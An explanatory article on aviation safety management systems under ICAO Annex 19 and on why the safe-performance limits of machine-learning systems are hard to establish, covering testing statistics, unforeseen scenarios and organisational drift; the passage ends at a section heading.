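# Safety management for AI systems whose limits of acceptable performance are unknown

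## What is a safety management system, and what does it compare performance with?

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risk, measuring safety and correcting problems. International rules require airlines, airports, aircraft manufacturers and air traffic services to have one. The organisation measures how safely it works without waiting for an accident, compares the result with a level that a responsible body has agreed to accept, and acts when the two differ.

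Software that learns from data now does safety-related work in cars, aircraft, ships and hospitals, which makes it harder to compare performance with an acceptable level. There may be no agreed level, or there may be one but nobody knows in which conditions the software meets it or how close today's operation is to falling short. Some of these problems are older than the software, as the history of aviation's rules shows.

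### The framework in Annex 19

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flying, sets out its rules on safety management in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its Council first adopted the annex in February 2013, largely by combining provisions from six other annexes. The rules bind States, which must require the companies they license to have a safety management system (SMS). The current text is in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which extends this requirement to certified heliports and to operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. Every SMS must include at least the same four components, which are divided into twelve elements.

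| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| Safety policy, objectives and resources | Management commitment; safety accountability and responsibilities; appointment of key safety personnel; coordination of emergency response planning; SMS documentation |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification; safety risk assessment and mitigation |
| Safety assurance | Safety performance measurement and monitoring; management of change; continual improvement of the SMS |
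| Safety promotion | Training and education; safety communication |

The policy component sets out who is accountable for what. An accountable executive signs the safety policy and cannot hand that accountability to anyone else, while a safety manager looks after the safety management system. The company must also name the levels of management that may decide whether a risk is tolerable, but the annex does not give them a figure to use in that decision.

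In risk management, staff look for hazards, both by investigating what has gone wrong and by searching for problems before they happen. They then assess each risk and put controls in place. Assurance means checking whether those controls work in practice. It includes the management of change. When an airline introduces a new aircraft type or new software, it has to identify how the change might affect risk and manage the result. Promotion covers training staff and explaining to them why a procedure exists or has changed.

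### One airline, once round the loop

The comparison happens in the assurance component. Suppose an airline makes 5,000 landings a quarter. Its safety objective is to have fewer runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway.

Next the airline needs a safety performance indicator (SPI), a metric for monitoring safety. A count of excursions would be a poor one. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) points out that accidents and serious incidents may happen once a year or not at all, which is too seldom to reveal a trend. An organisation with a clean record can feel confident while being "perilously close to an accident". The manual therefore pairs indicators of bad outcomes with indicators of the events that tend to come before them, and with measures of preventive work such as the share of pilots who have had the relevant training. The airline chooses to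 count unstabilised approaches, the events that precede excursions, in which the aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or badly lined up.

It counts them per 1,000 landings. The landings are the exposure, the amount of operation over which events are counted, and leaving exposure out can mislead badly. ICAO gives the case of an air traffic unit that records three altitude deviations in July and six in August. That looks alarming until someone notices that traffic doubled as well, in which case the rate has not moved. (ICAO's text has the rate falling, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

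Over the last two years the airline has averaged 12 unstabilised approaches per 1,000 landings, and management sets a target of 9 within two more years. In the manual's example, an organisation starts from 100 runway excursions per million movements in 2018 and aims to halve that by 2022. Its yearly milestones are 78, 64 and 55, with the largest reductions first because early gains usually come more easily. Staff given a target for the number of reports they file may hold back real events or submit trivial ones. ICAO advises leaving some indicators without a target and watching their trends.

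A target is where management would like the rate to go. The airline also needs a trigger, a value of the indicator at which a defined action must follow. One common method takes it from past data. These are the airline's last eight quarters, in unstabilised approaches per 1,000 landings:

13, 9, 13, 11, 15, 13, 9, 13

The mean is 12. The squared distances from 12 are 1, 9, 1, 1, 9, 1, 9 and 1, which average 4, so the standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) is the square root of 4, or 2. The trigger is the mean plus two standard deviations:

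12 + (2 × 2) = 16

ICAO describes alert levels at one standard deviation as well as two, often matched to the seniority of the manager who must respond. For this airline the lower level would be 14. If the quarterly rates are normally distributed and nothing about the operation changes, the rate will exceed 14 by chance in about one quarter in six, and 16 in about one in forty-four. That is a reason to have a fleet manager look into rates above 14 and a director look into rates above 16.

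The airline measures 17 in the next quarter, which crosses the trigger. This starts an evaluation but does not prove that anything has failed, and the people responsible may find that no remedy is needed. Suppose they trace most of the extra events to a new arrival route at one airport, where crews are being asked to descend late. They assess the risk, agree on a different procedure with the controllers, brief the pilots, and watch the same indicator in later quarters to see whether the fix worked.

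### What a trigger drawn from the past assumes

The figure of 16 depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, with the same sort of flying, the same aircraft and crews, and the same reporting habits. An unusual quarter is then a sign that something has changed, but the figure has little meaning if the assumption is false. A change in reporting habits can shift the indicator even when the flying stays the same. ICAO notes that people may report less after a change in working practices, until they accept it, and may report more when the legal protection for reporters changes.

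The method is also more lenient toward an erratic record. A second airline with quarters of 14, 6, 14, 10, 18, 14, 6 and 14 would have the same mean of 12 but twice the standard deviation, 4, so its trigger would be 20. A quarter at 19 would not set off its upper alarm, while the steadier airline would already investigate at 17. The manual openly acknowledges this effect.

The trigger can also rise as an operation gets worse. Suppose the first airline acts only at its upper level, and over the next two years records quarterly figures of 13, 14, 16, 14, 16, 15, 16 and 16. No figure exceeds 16, so the airline takes no action, although the mean has risen 25% to 15. Recalculating from those eight values raises the trigger to about 17.2, so a quarterly figure of 17 would no longer prompt an investigation.

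Triggers can still be useful. ICAO thinks they suit purely technical systems such as engines, where sensors produce plentiful and reliable data, better than operations that depend on people. Annex 19 does not require a trigger for each indicator. The airline used its trigger to compare its performance with its own history, and its target to compare it with the level it aims to reach. It could calculate both without deciding how many unstabilised approaches or excursions are acceptable.

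### The acceptable level that States could not set

Until November 2026, Annex 19 did contain a level of that sort, for whole countries. It required each State to set an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its civil aviation, a minimum expressed through indicators and targets. By 2018 many States had tried to do so. In *Challenges with the Implementation of the Concept of Acceptable Level of Safety* (2018), an ICAO conference paper, a large group including Australia, Brazil, Canada, Singapore and the members of the European Union reported that it was unclear how to carry out the idea, although its purpose was clear.

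The sponsors' main difficulty was combining the indicators. A State can see whether a single indicator met its target or crossed its trigger, but the acceptable level applied to the system as a whole, and the paper's example had six indicators. The sponsors could not say how many of the six had to go wrong before the country's aviation became unacceptable, whether some should weigh more than others, who should choose the weights, or whether a State should be excused for events outside its control. The annex did not contain answers either.

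Some States avoided this by reducing everything to one number, of accidents or of deaths. This created a political problem, because a government had to endorse an accident rate as acceptable. Other States treated the level as a process, in which officials met periodically to review the indicators, missed targets and exceeded triggers, and then formed a judgement. That is a sensible way to manage safety, but the sponsors conceded that it didn't answer the fundamental question of what the State's acceptable level is. One of their suggestions was to stop using the word "acceptable".

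ICAO's *Draft Report on Agenda Item 6.2* records that the conference committee backed a review. Chakib's *Annex 19 Amendment 2 Proposals* (2023) shows that, by the proposal stage, ICAO's specialists wanted to remove both the acceptable level and the safety performance targets. In explaining the proposal, ICAO called targets optional and possibly counter-productive, since people may behave badly just to meet them. The Council adopted a milder version on 23 June 2025, and it has applied since 26 November 2026.

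States must now establish indicators instead of an acceptable level, along with qualitative means to support the indicators as needed and targets "where appropriate". They use these to monitor the safety of their aviation system and its progress towards their own safety objectives. ICAO says it made the change because States had difficulty establishing a level, and it expects the aviation community to need two to five years to build the skills the new provisions require.

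Service providers, the airlines and other companies with an SMS, must now establish ways to measure and monitor their safety performance and their progress towards their safety objectives, and to validate the effectiveness of their risk controls. The older duty was to "verify" safety performance, which requires something to compare it with. The definition of an indicator has also changed and now covers progress towards an objective, as the slides in ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) show. Providers must also keep a description of their system that identifies where it meets other organisations, and look for hazards there. If an airline buys software that learns, the supplier would presumably be one of those organisations.

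An objective sets the direction in which performance should change, but a very safe airline and a dangerous one could both meet an objective such as "fewer excursions than last year". The annex still defines safety as the state in which the risks of aviation have been reduced to "an acceptable level", but the definition does not require anyone to put a number on that level.

Aviation's difficulties apply only partly here. Much of the trouble came from combining unlike measures across a whole country, and a hospital judging one diagnostic program has fewer measures to combine. The political difficulty does not shrink in the same way, because someone still has to decide how many missed tumours are tolerable, and there are several ways to set that number, all open to dispute. Aviation regulators could not agree on how to write down the acceptable level even though they had plain indicators,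 mandatory reporting and no learning software to assess.

### Terms that come with learning systems

A *trained model* is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs match the examples well enough. For instance, training on many chest scans labelled with diagnoses produces a model that can estimate the probability of pneumonia from a new scan. Engineers have no written rules to inspect, so most of what anyone knows about the model's performance comes from testing it on cases.

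Most models in safety-related use are *frozen*, meaning their learned parameters stay fixed in service until somebody deliberately updates them. A *continually learning* system changes itself in use. An update to a frozen system happens on a known date, so the airline or hospital can put it through the management of change process in its SMS. A continually learning system has no such date, and the system in use in November is no longer quite the one that was tested in March.

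The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For an automated car, it might be motorways in daylight without snow, and for the scan reader, it might be adults scanned on certain makes of machine. An ODD records what the designers intended, so the system may still perform badly in some conditions inside it or well in some conditions just outside it.

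A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks a top claim into smaller ones ("the car detects pedestrians at night", "the car stops when a sensor fails") and supports each with tests or analysis. Once the system is in service, indicators can be linked to these claims, so that a bad reading counts as evidence against a particular step of the argument. Someone still has to define what "acceptably safe" means.

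### Three unknowns

People who say that the limits of a learning system are unknown may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

The *acceptance criterion* is the level of risk or performance that a responsible body has agreed to tolerate. It is a decision, so testing cannot reveal it. It is unknown when nobody has made the decision or when several bodies have made different ones.

The *performance boundary* separates the conditions in which the system meets the acceptance criterion from those in which it does not. Its location is a matter of fact, and testing can in principle find it, but only once a criterion has been set. A stricter criterion shrinks the area inside the boundary even if the system does not change.

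The third unknown is the *present distance* from failing the criterion. Suppose a city permits a driverless shuttle on condition that it causes no more than one injury per million miles. Rain degrades the cameras, and above a boundary of 6 millimetres an hour the shuttle would no longer meet the condition, but nobody has found this boundary. Rain is falling tonight at 5 millimetres an hour. The criterion is settled and public, but the operator, who sees a shuttle running normally with a clean record, cannot tell that the margin is 1 millimetre an hour. A rain gauge would not help much, because the operator has no known boundary to compare the reading with. If wear on the cameras later lowers the boundary to 4 millimetres an hour, the shuttle will be on the wrong side of it even though the rain, route and software are the same.

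## Why are the limits of a learning system's safe performance unknown?

The shuttle's operator could find the 6-millimetre boundary by driving in heavier and heavier rain if the boundary depended on rain alone. But it also depends on light, speed, traffic, dirt on the lenses and much else, and ten such conditions with ten settings each make ten billion combinations. Engineers have always faced this problem. They need far fewer tests when they have a written account of correct behaviour, a theory that predicts what happens between tested conditions, a list of the conditions the machine will meet, or failures common enough to count. A learning system can lack all four.

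### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers verify a program by comparing its behaviour with a specification, which states what the program should do in each situation. Kroll and Berzins (2022) note in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, that people write the specification of ordinary software in advance, while a trained model's specification is only implicit in the choice of data and of the score the model is trained to improve. They ask what engineers should then verify the model against.

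Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why nobody writes a complete specification for a learning system. A vision system might have to find the people in an image, for example. Nobody knows how to turn that task into a complete set of rules about pixels, and anyone who did could probably program the rules directly instead of using machine learning. So the developers collect images, and annotators mark the people in them. The marked images serve as the specification, and any gaps or labelling mistakes become part of it.

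Such a specification can be accurate and still permit the wrong behaviour. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes a system that told bears from dogs partly by looking for snow in the background. Better labels would not have helped. If the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, the system would have scored well on them too by looking for snow.

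This cause has limits, because people can often recognise bad behaviour without being able to define good behaviour. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) makes this point. A car that hits a cyclist has failed under any specification. Engineers can also write exact rules for the whole vehicle, such as keeping two metres from pedestrians. But the car can apply that rule only to pedestrians it has detected, and nobody can specify detection. Even a correct measurement can mislead, as in Dietterich's example where the car correctly measures a two-metre gap, but only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way.

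### What one test reveals about the next

Suppose a steel beam bends 4 millimetres under 10 tonnes and 8 millimetres under 20. Engineers can calculate that it will bend 6 millimetres under 15 tonnes without testing it, because bending is proportional to load within the beam's elastic range. They set structural load limits by this kind of reasoning. A reactor's operating limits have similar support. Equations for heat flow link power, coolant flow and temperature, so a modest number of measurements can cover a range of conditions.

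Physical systems can fail suddenly, but theory predicts roughly where this will happen, and engineers set the limit well short of that point. For example, a slender column can buckle, and water boiling on a fuel rod can form a blanket of steam that stops the water from carrying heat away.

A modern trained model typically has no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour, according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), and small changes to its input can change its output chaotically. The National Academies committee reproduces a well-known demonstration on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet recognised a photograph of a school bus, but classified it as an ostrich after researchers altered the pixels by amounts too small to see.

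A simplified calculation shows how tiny changes to an image can change a model's answer. A colour image 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 brightness values. Suppose a model multiplies each by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds up the results, and answers "bus" if the total is above zero. Suppose also that ordinary images score a few hundred above or below zero. Moving every value one step on its 255-step scale, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces it by 150,000 × 0.01, or 1,500. That is enough to make the model stop answering "bus" for an ordinary image of one. Real networks are far more complicated, but the committee gives the same basic explanation, that small changes to many pixels add up to a large one.

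Developers have improved defences against adversarial attacks since AlexNet, but the committee found that accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to these attacks, had not risen much above 70%.

That figure describes a worst case, in which an attack searches through 150,000 values for the most damaging combination. Rain and glare aren't chosen to cause errors, so a model that does poorly on RobustBench might still fail very rarely in traffic. But the attacks show that a correct answer on one image guarantees little about the answer on a nearly identical one. Adelard concludes that if nobody can interpolate between test cases, showing that no defect remains would require testing every possible input.

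Dietterich proposes to measure how badly a model behaves between two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂. The test blends the two inputs in every proportion α from 0 to 1, and looks for the largest gap between the model's output f on the blend and the same blend of its two outputs:

max | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

If a model estimates the distance to the car ahead as 20 metres for one input and 30 metres for another, it should estimate about 25 metres for an equal blend of the two inputs. An estimate of 60 metres would be 35 metres higher than expected and would reveal a spike in the model's output between the two inputs.

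This would restore something like the engineer's confidence about the beam at 15 tonnes, but it works less well for camera images. Dietterich warns that the method for computing the maximum may not scale. A halfway blend of two photographs is a double exposure, which does not resemble a real road scene. The National Academies committee observes that images are all quite far apart when compared pixel by pixel, so it is hard to say which examples are neighbours. The idea looks more promising for models with a few numerical inputs. Mathematical proofs of robustness also exist, but they cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks.

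### Situations that nobody listed

A car can cause an accident when nothing in it has broken. The camera works and the software runs as its designers intended, but low sun hides a pedestrian. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with hazards of this sort, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". In its scheme, engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas:

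| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows another on a dry road in daylight | Low sun blinds the camera at a crossing, and the engineers have recorded the problem |
| Unknown | The car meets an unfamiliar design of road sign and would handle it correctly | A polished tanker reflects the road behind, the car treats the reflection as open road, and no engineer has thought of this |

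Engineers shrink the known hazardous area by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They shrink the unknown hazardous area by using analysis, simulation and road testing to find the scenarios in it. Each scenario they find becomes part of the known hazardous area, where they can address it. No search can prove that the unknown hazardous area is empty, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, an argument that again requires an acceptance criterion.

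Finding the limits of safe performance also requires estimating hazards that nobody has seen. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good helps a little. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips, and 40 kinds of hazard occur exactly once. Roughly 40 in 10,000 later trips, or 0.4%, will then bring a new kind of hazard. This estimate assumes that future trips resemble past ones, counts only the hazards that somebody noticed, and does not show how severe the next one will be.

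Future trips may not resemble past ones. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls an environment an "open context" when nobody can describe it fully enough to define the right behaviour for all conditions. Such an environment can also change over time and produce conditions that the system's designers never considered.

Staying inside the operational design domain does not solve this. A domain of "motorways in daylight" can still include new kinds of vehicle, and the National Academies committee expects systems in open worlds to encounter novelty even within their domain. The car may also rely on a learned component to judge whether it is in fog, and that component makes errors too.

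Developers can add a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training examples. But a model learns to represent only the features it needed in training. If the training vehicles varied in size and colour but never in how they moved, the detector may be unable to detect unusual movement. Testing the detector is also difficult because it requires novel examples, and developers who have some will usually want to train on them, which makes them no longer novel. The committee concludes that both kinds of detector depend on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

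Car makers have largely turned to scenario-based testing, in which they construct difficult situations instead of waiting to meet them on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) finds that the method has no sound rule for when to stop. A developer may test every scenario on a list and still not know the remaining risk, because coverage measures which situations the tests included, not how often they occur in traffic.

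The number of faults removed can be a poor measure of how much safer a system has become. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing ten such faults prevents 10/5,000, or 0.002, failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, a hundred times as many. A tester who counts the faults found would prefer the first result. Rare faults matter more in a fleet, since 5,000 vehicles sharing a 5,000-year fault would have about one failure a year in total. In principle, testers can estimate the remaining risk by weighting each scenario by its frequency on the road, but they need to know those frequencies.

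### Failures too rare to count

If theory cannot fill the gaps between tests, the remaining option is to operate the system and count its failures. This works well for common failures but very badly for rare ones.

Let p be the unknown probability of a serious failure in one operation. Suppose the system completes n operations without a failure, and that the operations are independent and all carry the same risk. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

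(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million operations requires about three million operations without a failure, which follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. An airline with 5,000 landings a quarter would need 150 years to complete that many landings. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million operations.

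*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

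A car can also meet the safety target and still fail this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of passing. A car twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%.

In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly and asks why anyone would test with only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate they would pass 275 million miles in under six months. The arithmetic is right, and driverless fleets have begun to build up their own records. But Kalra and Paddock were asking whether developers could prove safety before selling rides to the public, and a test with 100,000 cars on ordinary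 roads would already involve the public.

Jones was answering Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher who had conceded that the car and its use normally change, although the calculation assumes they don't. After a software update in the third month, for example, it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count. Strigini still thinks the calculation is useful, because evidence that is insufficient even under ideal assumptions is certainly insufficient without them.

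Aviation requires much greater reliability than road traffic does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, it would take an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to avoid such long tests.

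One could track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six experimental programs. For the first program, the trend reached the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If the versions fail independently, and each fails once in a million executions, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would allow. To prove that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would need as much testing as they would without the vote. The same problem seems to apply to two neural networks that learned from the same images, since both may have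 the same gaps.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrinks to about 16 months. The exception doesn't cover a flight-control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second. It might cover a system that reads hospital scans, because a computer can work through archived scans far faster than patients arrive. The supply of trusted diagnoses would then limit testing, because three million test scans need three million diagnoses. Even with those diagnoses, the scans would represent only past patients.

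### When earlier evidence helps

All these figures are based on clean operation alone. In practice, a developer also has evidence from design reviews, simulations and other tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much difference this evidence can make. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited statement of belief and assumes the worst about everything the statement leaves open.

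Suppose that before road testing, an assessor has good reason to be 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is odds of 9 to 1. The worst assumption about the other 10% is that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the hardest possibility to rule out. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a car with the human death rate has about a 47% chance of causing no deaths, and the much safer car has a 99% chance. Driving that far without causing a death multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.47, or about 2.1, which raises them from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1. So 69 million miles without a death are enough, which is a quarter of the RAND figure.

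An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171 to reach 95% confidence. That takes 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

In the favourable case, the assessor has most of the confidence before the first mile, so it must rest on evidence other than the driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest a backup safety channel that contains no machine learning and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The car and its driving conditions must also stay the same, and no one can be killed. Their method becomes much stricter once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, an assessor with the same 90% starting confidence would need about 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion in the RAND analysis. No amount of driving without a death will justify a claim stronger than the goal the assessor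 began with.

Safety assessments also depend on the quality of the records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by staying passive when it should act. If the log counts both kinds of failure together, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

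### Are ordinary software and human operators any different?

Much of this applies to machines and people that society already trusts. Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary software. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate statistically.

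An individual human's driving record is also too short to establish a low fatality rate. If a driver covers 500,000 miles in a lifetime without causing a death, the rule of three shows only that their rate is probably below 600 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 500 times the average. Statisticians know the average because Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year. Driving examiners also don't know the exact combination of fatigue, rain and darkness at which a particular applicant becomes dangerous.

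Conventional systems can also have rare serious failures and open environments, but learning systems differ in what other evidence of safety is available. British nuclear regulators judge conventional software by how well its makers developed it and by an independent assessment of the result. Adelard finds that learned components weaken both. Reviewers cannot trace a requirement through the design to the parameters that fulfil it, so good development practice gives less assurance. Independent assessors must rely mostly on testing the model from outside. Learned models are also harder to repair. A programmer can often correct one faulty rule without changing the rest, whereas retraining a model to remove one error can alter its behaviour on every input.

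Designers of conventional systems can also choose methods that they understand completely. *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform* (Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito, 1991) recommends techniques that engineers can fully characterise mathematically over more powerful ones that they can study only by simulation and testing. This is good advice for building a flight computer, but it is less useful for recognising pedestrians, which only the more powerful techniques do well.

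Unlike human drivers, whose weaknesses vary from person to person, a fleet running the same model has the same blind spot in every car. This is part of the difference between them. A single unusual situation, such as a new kind of road marking, could cause failures across a city on the same day, while one person's blind spot affects one car.

The National Academies committee contrasts an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the image benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that current methods achieve for critical subsystems. It considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose, because mislabelling one image doesn't necessarily cause a crash, and a car has many successive frames in which to detect the same pedestrian. The committee argues more convincingly that training usually minimises the average error,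 so a model can become more accurate on common cases while becoming less accurate on rare ones, which may be the most dangerous.

The committee therefore finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. It wants developers to verify the components' accuracy in each scenario across the whole operational domain, and it wants the rest of the system to allow for the components' mistakes. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which gives the camera a better view and leaves more time to stop.

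## How does a safe operation move towards a limit nobody can see?

An operation can move closer to its limit without anyone deciding to take more risk. Suppose a hospital uses a program to read scans, and radiologists double-check 40% of the scans it calls clear. To save money, management cuts that share by a twentieth of its current value after each quarter without a serious mistake. The hospital would fail its acceptance criterion if the share fell below 20%, but nobody has worked this out. After n such quarters the share is 40% × 0.95ⁿ, which is 20.5% after 13 quarters and 19.5% after 14. The hospital therefore passes this limit after three and a half years, with little to distinguish that quarter from the one before.

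In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) draws on court reports from several disasters, including those at Chernobyl and at the chemical plant in Bhopal. He argues that the organisations had migrated towards an accident over time, under competitive pressure to cut costs, and that the disasters did not come from a coincidence of independent faults.

### Three boundaries and two pressures

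Rasmussen pictures an operation as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first makes the operation too expensive, and the business fails. Crossing the second gives the staff more work than they can manage. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, where an error may become an accident. This last boundary corresponds to the performance boundary of a learning system.

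Inside this space, people have a good deal of freedom in how they do their jobs. Whoever writes an instruction can't foresee every local condition and often writes for one task at a time, while the staff have several under way. Rasmussen says that in practice people never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by working to rule. They try small variations instead, which he compares to Brownian movement, the random motion of particles in a gas.

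Random variation in how people work has no overall direction, but two pressures give it one. Management rewards cheaper ways of working, and staff find easier ones themselves. Together these move the operation away from the limits on cost and workload, and very likely towards the limit of acceptable performance. People notice savings of money and effort straight away, whereas a loss of safety margin may have no visible effect.

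### How layers of defence hide the loss

Hazardous operations usually have several defences, so that one failure does no harm. Rasmussen points out that this also hides the failure. When one defence lapses, the others still prevent the accident, and work looks normal.

Suppose a dangerous situation arises 1,000 times a year, and three departments each run an independent check that misses one case in 100. All three miss the same case one time in a million. Each department then finds a quicker version of its check that misses one case in ten.

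| Departments using the quicker check | Chance that all three miss | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 years |
| One | 1 in 100,000 | 100 years |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 10 years |
| Three | 1 in 1,000 | 1 year |

A department that assumes the other two checks are unchanged will calculate that its own shortcut leads to one accident a century. Together, the three shortcuts lead to one a year. With two shortcuts, the risk is a hundred times what it was with none, but the chance of a year without an accident is still about 90%.

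Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, lorries carried excess loads, and the ship took too many passengers, all of which reduced its stability. Other people had moved the ship to a new route, put its crew under time pressure and changed how it docked. These decision-makers worked in different places and at different times, and could not see the combined effect of their decisions. Rasmussen concludes that in these conditions, a quite normal variation in one person's behaviour can trigger the accident. Preventing that act would probably only have postponed it.

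### Rasmussen's advice

Rasmussen expects people to adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up, as some drivers may do when they get better brakes. If widening the margin also makes loss of control more sudden, this remedy may leave the operation less safe than before.

Safety campaigns counteract the pressure to cut cost and effort, but only while they last. Suppose the hospital holds a campaign every two years that raises the share of double-checked scans by a tenth. The share falls to 26.5% after eight quarters, recovers to 29.2%, and then drops below 20% in the sixteenth quarter instead of the fourteenth, a delay of six months. To hold the share steady, the hospital would have to make up a loss of about 5% every quarter.

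Rasmussen prefers to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work, and give them a chance to learn to cope near it. The hospital could do the first two by displaying the current share beside the 20% limit. Rasmussen also suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin, since a large margin tends to erode unpredictably.

This is good advice for the hospital, where one calculation would reveal the limit. It is harder to follow with the driverless shuttle, because nobody knows that its limit is 6 millimetres of rain an hour. The operator can at least make a provisional limit visible and let staff practise taking over when the cameras begin to fail.

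### When practice changes and when the standard changes

*Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of this literature, summarises two books about American disasters that describe related processes. Scott Snook, an organisational theorist and former military engineer, studied a 1994 incident in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. He described practical drift as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* explains that units adapt the rules to their own circumstances and so move away from the central design. These adaptations can work well until units that have adapted differently need to rely on one another.

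The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had suffered damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Those flights all returned safely, and managers approved waivers. People at NASA gradually stopped seeing the damage as a deviation, a process that Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The seals then failed completely on an unusually cold launch day.

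The airline that counts unstabilised approaches can show how the three accounts differ. Suppose a written rule requires its pilots to abandon any such approach and try again. Rasmussen would look at the fuel costs and tight schedules that push crews to land anyway. Snook would look for crews at one airport who have come to judge for themselves which approaches are good enough, which works until a controller there expects them to follow the rule. Vaughan would look at the safety office, where staff have seen hundreds of these landings end well and no longer regard them as abnormal. The airline also normalised deviance when it recalculated its trigger, which rose from 16 to 17.2 as its record got worse.

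In its wider sense, practical drift covers any gradual loosening of safeguards in an operation that still appears safe. An airline worried about it would have to watch its schedules, send observers to compare practice with procedure, and record every waiver and relaxed limit.

### Can anyone recognise drift before the accident?

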